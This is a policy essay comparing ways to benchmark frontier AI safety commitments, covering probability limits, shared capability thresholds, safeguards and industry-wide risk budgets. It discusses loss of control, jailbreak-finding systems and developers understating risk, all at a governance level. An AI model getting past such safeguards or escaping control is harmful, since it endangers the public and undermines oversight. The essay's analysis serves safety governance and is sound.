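
| | Attempts a year | Chance of passing safeguards | Chance of then succeeding | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every factor a third as large | 0.67 | 0.33% | 0.17% | About 4 in a million |
| Best estimate | 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every factor three times as large | 6 | 3% | 1.5% | 27 in 10,000 |

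The highest figure is more than 700 times the lowest, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the model is well within the limit or far over it.

All three factors are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If the errors are independent and each factor has a 90% chance of lying within its threefold range, the total has a 90% chance of lying between about 1.5 in 100,000 and 7 in 10,000. (This assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The limit is still in the middle of that range. The average over all the possibilities is about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit, because the risk can be much further above the best estimate than below it. So a developer that reports only its best estimate can appear to meet the limit even when the average risk is above it.

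A developer could also cheat easily. If its honest estimate were 1.9 in 10,000, it could lower each of the three factors by 20% and get just under 1 in 10,000, and no single change would look suspicious. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step, which would make this harder.

The carbon budget is uncertain too, but that uncertainty is the same for every company, and outsiders can measure each company's emissions fairly well. So they can see that one target allows twice as much CO2 as another, even if they don't know exactly how large the budget is. With AI, much of the uncertainty is in each developer's own estimate of the risk.

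### Working with uncertain estimates

A regulator could deal with the uncertainty by judging developers on the top of the range instead of the best estimate. HSE similarly requires stricter measures the less certain it is about a serious danger. When it sets exposure limits for toxic substances, for example, it builds in safety factors that depend partly on the quality of the data. The EU Code also requires a safety margin, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often don't include one.

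In the example, the developer would fail because the top of its range is 27 in 10,000. To pass, it could improve its safeguards until attackers had a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting past them instead of 1 in 100. It could also gather better evidence. If testers made 1,000 realistic attempts and got past the safeguards ten times, the true success rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. This would lower the top of the range for the total from 27 to about 16 in 10,000. The developer would still fail, but it would have a reason to keep testing.

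The drawback is that somebody has to decide how wide the range should be. If each factor could be off tenfold instead of threefold, the top of the range would be 1 in 10, and only a model with almost no dangerous abilities could pass. The verdict would then depend more on the assessors' caution than on their knowledge of the model.

Standard methods would make the estimates more consistent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, describes a procedure in which experts make estimates alone, discuss and revise them, and then combine the results. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data is lacking. SaferAI's results suggest that the procedure doesn't make experts agree, but it could make developers' estimates comparable. If every developer had to use the same figures for the number of attackers and the chance that an attack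 succeeds, errors in those figures would affect them all equally. A model whose safeguards fail 1 time in 1,000 would be ten times safer than one whose safeguards fail 1 time in 100, whatever the other figures were. Outsiders could then rank developers, but they still wouldn't know whether the best one was safe enough.

Estimates could also improve as incidents accumulate, as they did for nuclear power. For rare catastrophes, though, a clean record proves very little. Experience alone would justify 95% confidence that an annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 only after about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Data on smaller incidents and near misses is more promising, because it can correct individual factors in the estimates, such as how often people try to misuse a model or how often its safeguards fail.

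That requires developers to report what happens. If California's allegations about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents are right, anyone relying on the public record would have been wrong by a factor of three on that input alone.

A numerical limit could still identify the worst cases before anyone agreed on the exact odds. If a developer's best estimate were 1 in 100, even the bottom of the threefold range would be about 4 in 10,000, and the model would fail. The limit would be much less useful for approving a model, since the whole range would have to lie below it.

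### Which numbers have people proposed?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked developers to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. That limit is far stricter than the one in the example. By the same calculation, confirming it from experience alone would take 300 million years of safe operation, so the proof would have to come from understanding how the systems work.

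Specific proposals like this are rare. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon, but only to illustrate the kind of risk a company might be accepting.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked how experts would use a number, though they didn't ask for one either. In autumn 2024, 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

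| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within the thresholds | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, ALARP should apply | 0.90 |
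| Thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries should help justify those for AI | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A developer should follow a strict rule, such as not deploying a model that exceeds the threshold | 0.00 |

The experts wanted a level of risk to be defined as unacceptable, but were neutral on average about whether exceeding it should block a model's release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this neutrality mainly to unreliable risk estimates. The experts' position is reasonable for now, but if a developer can exceed the limit and still release its model, the limit is only a weak test of whether a safety commitment is adequate.

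Survey respondents also gave only mild support to Koessler and colleagues' main proposal, to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. On a related statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, the average rating was 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.08 among those in it. Only about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector, so the difference is suggestive at best. But if developers set capability thresholds without reference to a level of risk, outsiders cannot tell whether those thresholds are too high.

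## Could capability levels with required safeguards be the benchmark for AI?

Developers already use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Testers only have to find out what the model can do and whether the safeguards are in place, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Each company writes its own thresholds, but several groups have proposed shared ones.

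### From a threat to a decision

Help with biological weapons is the best-developed example. A developer gets from the threat to a decision in five steps:

1. **Threat model.** The developer describes who might cause harm and what stops them today. For instance, someone with a biology degree might want to spread a dangerous virus but lack the practical skill to grow it.
2. **Capability threshold.** It defines how much help from a model would remove that obstacle.
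3. **Evaluation.** It tests whether the model can give such help. Testers might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or compare how well novices plan the work with and without it.
4. **Required safeguard.** If the model has reached the threshold, stronger protection is due. This usually includes classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. It also includes security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.
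5. **Decision.** Somebody judges whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone through all five steps. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI outlined its preparations in June as its models approached its threshold for biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though neither had definitive evidence that it could.

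### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The table compares the first biological threshold in three frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April, and the company was still applying it in 2026. The Google DeepMind column describes the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, except for the last row, which comes from the February 2025 version.

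| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model helps people with low to medium resources in ways that add expected harm on a severe scale |
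| Safeguards due | Classifiers, access controls, a search for ways round them, and security for the weights | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, before release | A case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and basic security for the weights |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leaders, after advice from an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
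| If rivals lack safeguards | Anthropic plans to keep its own | OpenAI may relax its own, under conditions | Google's measures may depend on what others adopt |

The triggers describe roughly the same danger, but each depends on an undefined word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". Two companies could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

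OpenAI's trigger measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, according to the full wording quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This fixed baseline is an advantage because it doesn't change when other companies release stronger models, which avoids the "boiling frog" effect. Anthropic's second, higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, has a similar fixed baseline. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could do without one of the few world-leading specialists it would have needed with only the AI models of 2023.

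The companies differ most on how to respond to competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause covered in AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

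A reasonable argument for the clause is that one developer's safeguards may prevent little harm if a terrorist can get the same help from a model without them. By contrast, every tonne of emissions a company avoids reduces warming, whatever its competitors do.

But the argument applies only to misuse. If a developer loses control of its own model, the resulting harm adds to any harm other companies' models cause. A rival's carelessness therefore does little to justify relaxing safeguards against misalignment.

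### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this rule with two lists: plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

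| Date | Change | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Full safeguards for future thresholds become recommendations for the industry | Weaker, and conditional on rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months | Stronger |
| April 2026 | An independent trust that helps to govern the company can demand outside review of those reports | Stronger |
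| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Narrower definition of the threshold for AI-accelerated research | Harder to trigger |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | Stronger |

Anthropic made the first change eight days before it first applied that security standard. It said biological misuse is more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but a developer is not working to an outside standard if it can narrow a requirement the week before it has to meet it.

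The 2026 policy still obliges Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving what the policy calls "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, it must match them. Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation and a fairly likely one. Anthropic could then go ahead, though it would have to explain its reasoning in a risk report and get its board's approval.

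An Anthropic executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The blogger TheZvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

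GovAI's point is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic. It also shows that a company's own thresholds can't serve as the benchmark, because Anthropic's were strictest when its models were furthest from reaching them.

### Thresholds that outsiders write

If every developer had to meet the same thresholds, none could excuse ignoring them by saying that its rivals did too. Anthropic itself argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

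Shared capability thresholds would set the same condition for every model of a given type, so they would resemble the SBTi's milestones, such as its closing dates for coal plants, more than its sector pathways. They would be simpler than a pathway because there is nothing to divide among companies. But the SBTi takes its milestones from scenarios that limit warming to a given temperature, and nobody has yet derived a set of capability thresholds from an agreed limit on risk.

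The research organisation RAND has come closest to setting a shared standard for one safeguard, the protection of model weights. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
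| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND also lists security measures for each level but leaves others to decide which models need which level. Google DeepMind recommends security in line with SL2 for models that reach its first biological threshold. Anthropic suggests that the industry will probably need roughly SL4 for models that could help create new kinds of weapons.

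Because both companies refer to the same scale, an outsider can see what the choice means. SL2 is not designed to stop ten professional criminals with $1 million, so they might be able to steal a model that Google considers dangerous enough to need protection. An outsider couldn't draw a similar conclusion from a promise of "appropriate" security. One could define other safeguards in the same way, for example by requiring classifiers to withstand attacks by ten skilled people for three months.

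Other groups have tried to set the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how developers choose risks and thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper gives developers a common vocabulary, but each member still sets its own thresholds.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, go further in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). They recommend specific thresholds for some risks in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. Since data is scarce, they advise setting "good, not perfect" thresholds. Their advice was partly for companies that had to set thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but those companies were free to ignore it.

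An Oxford proposal, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It argues for common tiers, so that the same label would mean the same level of danger at every company. It describes how a standard could develop but leaves most of the content to later work, so a regulator can't yet use it to decide which tier a model belongs in.

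The most developed shared scheme may be the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy. For each risk, it sets a red line where the danger becomes intolerable and a yellow line as an early warning that stronger safeguards are due. The laboratory then tested leading models from several companies. It found none past a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

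That exercise resembles the Transition Pathway Initiative's ratings of companies that did not ask to be rated. But the laboratory also develops models, and companies are not obliged to act when their models pass a yellow line. The developer still chooses its safeguards and decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of shared threshold in November 2026. Each company would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

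Loss is appealing because it is a single number that a company can't easily dispute. But it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a weapon. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

### Are the safeguards strong enough?

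If governments agreed on a threshold for biological capabilities and on the safeguards required at that threshold, a validator could reject a framework that lacked those safeguards. The validator still couldn't tell whether a developer that had them was safe, because nobody has shown how much a given set of safeguards reduces the risk.

Anthropic's policy, for example, promises classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones it introduced. This prevents the company from weakening its protection, but the first classifiers may not have been good enough. The policy's broader aim is to keep individuals and small teams from becoming "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it puts no figure on "significantly".

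Developers do have evidence about how well their safeguards resist attack. Many offer rewards to outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic also built an automated system to find jailbreaks. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system met the goal of matching or exceeding the combined results of outsiders under the rewards Anthropic offered between April and September 2026.

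That is useful progress, but it measures only the jailbreaks people have found, and the danger comes from undiscovered ones. A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed could help. Suppose the automated system finds 50 jailbreaks and the outsiders find 40, with 20 found by both. The system has found half of the outsiders' jailbreaks, so its 50 may be about half of all that exist, which would put the total around 100. The two searches found 70 between them, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

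The estimate would be too low if some jailbreaks are hard for everyone to find, and a determined attacker may use those. A validator would also need to know how many people will try to jailbreak the model, and how many of those who succeed could then build a weapon. A full answer therefore requires the risk estimate that capability thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Tests that models outgrow

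The evaluations stop working as models improve. A test saturates when the best models get almost everything right, and it can then no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a model that answers every written question about a virus may still be of limited use to someone in a laboratory.

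In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported this difficulty with its threshold for AI research. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Safety margins have also proved hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, so that if a model passed its tests, one trained at six times the effective scale would still be below the threshold. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to show this, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods. It replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make a model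 look less capable than it was.

METR measures how fast AI models are improving by their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

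At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Anthropic's risk reports are three to six months apart, and time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in that time. The EU Code normally requires a reassessment only once a year.

Rapid progress also makes the tests more expensive, because measuring how long a task takes a skilled person usually means paying skilled people to do it. If the trend continued for another year, the longest time horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks per task. These figures concern software, so they don't show how fast models are improving at biology. But whoever writes a shared standard would probably have to replace its tests several times while governments were still negotiating the first version. It would be better to agree on the thresholds in general terms and let a technical body keep the tests up to date.

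### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Software tasks matter for another threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

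Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' normal progress in one. If companies normally make training nine times more effective each year, through more computing power and better methods, a doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective in a year. The July revision added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if AI tools doubled the speed of research while other factors halved it, progress would continue at the old rate and the threshold would not be met, even though progress would be half as fast without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

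Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. If the normal rate of progress were 2% lower than Anthropic assumed, the same evidence would put the factor above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An early warning should work this way, with models reaching the threshold before they become dangerous.

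Anthropic's public position changed within days. On 2 November 2026, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

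These statements don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the last is about the company's research as a whole. Zinner also gives a good reason to rely on expectations. By the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it has already happened. Anthropic had admitted to investors that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards.

So the decision was probably the cautious one. But a less cautious company could have looked at the same evidence, expected less acceleration, and announced nothing, and outsiders couldn't have shown that it was wrong. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on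 the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

It is also unclear what Anthropic must do once the threshold is met. Its plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but does not include a halt. Its duty to delay in certain situations depends on whether it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic's determination was about expected progress and did not identify such a model.

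On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause goes beyond the measures listed in its plan for this threshold. The policy lets the company pause and resume whenever it sees fit. Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which would put at least part of this decision outside the company's control.

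### What outsiders can check now

The threshold for AI research is the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence consists of a company's internal data and forecasts. For biological weapons, outsiders with access to a model can repeat the tests, see whether the classifiers are running and try to get past them. They don't need to know how many terrorists there are or how likely each is to succeed. Two testers may disagree about whether a model's help is "significant", but they will rarely differ by a factor of ten, as SaferAI's human experts and language model sometimes did when estimating the damage from cybercrime.

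Capability thresholds have also changed what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because of their biological thresholds, before any known attack forced them to. A limit on the probability of catastrophe might instead have led to months of argument about how likely catastrophe was.

This is a good reason to adopt shared thresholds before anyone can measure the risk properly. They would be most useful against developers that have no safeguards when most experts think safeguards are needed. A regulator could apply a common threshold for biological capabilities to a company that had never published a framework, and could reject a framework with a much higher threshold. The standard could start with RAND's security levels and a fixed baseline like OpenAI's, both of which already exist.

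Passing would show only that a developer had taken the precautions that experts currently recommend for that kind of model, not that those precautions were enough. HSE similarly relies on established good practice for everyday hazards.

Shared thresholds would also not limit the combined risk from all developers. Suppose the required safeguards leave each developer with a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year with five developers and about 1 in 1,000 with 50, even if every developer met the standard.

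## Could society set a total budget of AI risk and divide it among developers?

Small risks add up across developers and over time. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. Each developer has a 0.999 chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that all ten do is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The combined risk is therefore about 1% a year. Over ten years it is much larger:

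> 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

The exponent is 100 because each of the ten developers takes the annual risk ten times. With twenty developers, the chance of catastrophe over the decade would be 18%. A regulator could tolerate a risk of 0.1% a year from one company but not an almost one in ten chance of catastrophe per decade from the whole industry.

A societal risk budget would work from the top down, like a carbon budget. Governments would set a ceiling on the total risk from all developers, and an allocation rule would give each developer a share. If the ceiling were 0.1% a year, ten developers could average at most 0.01% each.

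### Choosing the total

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide how much risk of human extinction from transformative AI to accept. If the danger came all at once, the planner would accept a risk below 0.28%. If most of it came 50 years later because people had lost the ability to correct the AI, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance of that loss. If the danger never ended and grew as people became richer, the planner would accept no risk.

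The answer depends heavily on how the danger would unfold, which an economic model can't determine. These figures also cover the whole future, so they are much stricter than annual limits of the same size. An extinction risk budget of 0.1% a year would add up to more than 0.28% by the third year and 9.5% over a century. To keep the long-run total small, the annual budget would have to keep falling, just as emissions have to reach net zero to stay within any fixed carbon budget. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%.

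There may be no budget left to divide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Even 10% is about 36 times the planner's 0.28%. The comparison is loose, because Amodei's figure is a personal judgement and covers more than extinction. But if the true risk were close to his figure, a risk budget would resemble the negative carbon budgets that some calculations give for 1.5°C.

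### Dividing 0.1% among ten developers

Proposals to divide a total budget of AI risk among developers are rare. The closest is an undated web page, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, which takes the carbon budget as its model. Policymakers would set the total and give shares to sectors such as healthcare and finance. Each sector would divide its share among organisations, which would divide theirs among their AI systems. The page considers several rules for allocating shares, which organisations could trade. Other work uses "risk budget" more narrowly. *CENTRY* (2026), for instance, divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models of a single AI system.

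The next table applies three rules to ten imaginary developers whose combined risk is 1% a year. Two are large, and one of them is much more careless than the other. Governments want to reduce the total to 0.1%. The table gives risks in chances per 100,000 each year. Adding them up is accurate enough when they are this small.

| | Share of computing power | Risk now | Equal shares | Shares by computing power | Shares by present risk |
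|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, careful developer | 40% | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Large, careless developer | 30% | 500 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Each of eight small developers | 3.75% | 50 | 10 | 3.75 | 5 |
| All ten | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Small developers do best under equal shares, because they have to cut their risk by 80% while the careless giant has to cut its risk by 98%. But a company could get a second share by splitting in two.

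Dividing the budget according to computing power favours the large, careful developer, which has to cut its risk by only 60%. One could defend this because bigger developers probably provide more of the benefits, but it would also reward companies for buying more chips.

The last rule, grandfathering, would divide the budget in proportion to each developer's current risk. If every developer had to cut its risk by 90%, a careless one that started five times as dangerous as a careful rival would be allowed to remain five times as dangerous. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their risk just before regulators divided the budget and to understate it afterwards. Grandfathering is already hard to justify for emissions, and it is harder to justify for AI because it would allow the most risk to the developers that had taken the least care.

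Dividing the budget by computing power would also require deciding whom to count. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If regulators gave shares to everyone who uses AI chips, most of the budget might go to organisations that don't build frontier models.

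Trading would let a developer that can reduce its risk cheaply sell part of its share to one that can't. When companies trade carbon permits, total emissions stay the same because the buyer's tonne is identical to the seller's. With risk permits, total risk could rise, because the seller might have lowered only its estimate of its risk while the buyer took on real additional risk.

### How aviation regulators divided a total

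Aircraft engineers already work with a share of a risk total. Regulators say that any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the number goes back to British officials' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They derived it in four steps:

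1. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about 1 in a million per flight hour.
2. They estimated that roughly 10% of such accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, which made 1 in 10 million the ceiling for all systems together.
3. They assumed that a plane had no more than 100 "failure conditions" in its systems that could cause a catastrophe.
4. They divided the ceiling equally among the 100, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

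The third step made the limit practical. Without it, engineers could not tell whether a plane met the overall target until they had analysed all its systems together, according to the older European guidance *AMJ25.1309 Change15*. The guidance also says that the choice of 100 was arbitrary.

An AI regulator could do the same by assuming that there would never be more than 100 developers and dividing a total risk of 0.1% a year into 100 shares of 1 in 100,000. New companies could then join without anyone recalculating the existing shares, which the SBTi's formulas don't allow. The drawback is that if there were only ten developers, they would together have to stay within a tenth of the total while the other 90 shares went unused.

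But the aviation limit is a rate per flight hour, so it works more like an emissions intensity target than a carbon budget. If planes had a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of a catastrophic systems failure, 50 million flight hours a year would lead to about five such accidents, and 100 million would lead to about ten. The number of accidents could double even if every plane met the limit. A similar limit for AI, such as a maximum risk per model, would have the same weakness.

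The regulators also don't rely on the number alone. The FAA notes that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. Under the fail-safe principle behind the original British standard, no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The guidance exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the calculation, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can work out its probability. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or show that the equipment is reliable.

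The aviation precedent supports dividing up a total risk budget where engineers can estimate the risk from each part, as with hydraulic pump failures, and requiring specific safeguards where they can't, as with evacuations. Most AI catastrophes seem closer to the evacuation case.

### Where risk behaves differently from carbon

If ten companies each emit a million tonnes of CO2, the total is always ten million tonnes. Risks add up this way only if they have separate causes. Suppose ten AI developers all rely on the same safeguard, which has a 0.1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.1%, not the 1% given by adding the ten risks, although a single failure could cause ten catastrophes.

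This error is on the safe side for a regulator, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the individual risks. If the individual estimates are right and their sum is within the budget, the actual chance is too.

Common causes of failure create larger errors within those estimates. A developer might have three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 and, by treating them as independent, calculate that all three will fail together 1 time in a million. If the same trick defeats all of them, the true figure is 1 in 100. Aircraft engineers must check whether a single cause, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a shared manufacturing error, could disable systems that are supposed to be independent. A risk budget for AI would need similar checks within each developer and between developers.

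One developer's model can also change the risk from another's. Suppose a careful company releases a strong model, and a rival responds by cutting its testing short, which raises the rival's annual risk from 0.1% to 0.15%. It isn't obvious whose share should cover the extra 0.05 percentage points. A model can also reduce the risk from another company's model, if people use it to find and repair security flaws that the other could have exploited. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* raises the related question of whether a risk belongs to the developer of a model, the company that deploys it or the person who uses it. The GHG Protocol settles such questions for emissions by convention, which works because the amount of CO2 is the same whoever has to report it.

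Unlike a tonne of CO2, a unit of risk is also only an estimate, and the estimates in the earlier example of AI-assisted attacks differed by a factor of more than 700. Two developers could therefore each report a risk of 0.01% while one used far more of the budget than the other. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an overview on the same website as the carbon comparison, calls verification the weakest link in AI safety because current tests have neither mathematical guarantees nor the track record of industrial safety audits.

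Experience would also be slow to reveal an error in the total. Even if the annual risk were 1%, ten times the budget, there would still be a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe.

Emitters can make up for some of their excess CO2 later, but nobody can offset an AI catastrophe after it has happened. According to the website, a developer could reduce the total risk in advance by paying for safety measures elsewhere, although someone else might have taken the same measures anyway.

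CO2 from a careless year stays in the atmosphere, but a risk that didn't lead to harm may leave nothing behind. A developer that ran a 1% risk last year and avoided harm hasn't necessarily made this year more dangerous. Regulators might still reduce its future share of the risk budget as a penalty, to deter others from taking similar risks, but there would be no physical buildup to offset.

### Counting computation instead

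Since nobody can count risk directly, regulators might limit something they can count, most obviously training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins. But Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer attention.

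Current laws use training compute as a rough proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26. Developers that pass these thresholds take on extra duties but may still train models as large as they like.

A cap would forbid training runs above a set size. Some proposed international agreements rely on such caps and on inspectors who check how developers use their chips. A cap would have to apply nearly everywhere to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race to build superintelligence would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

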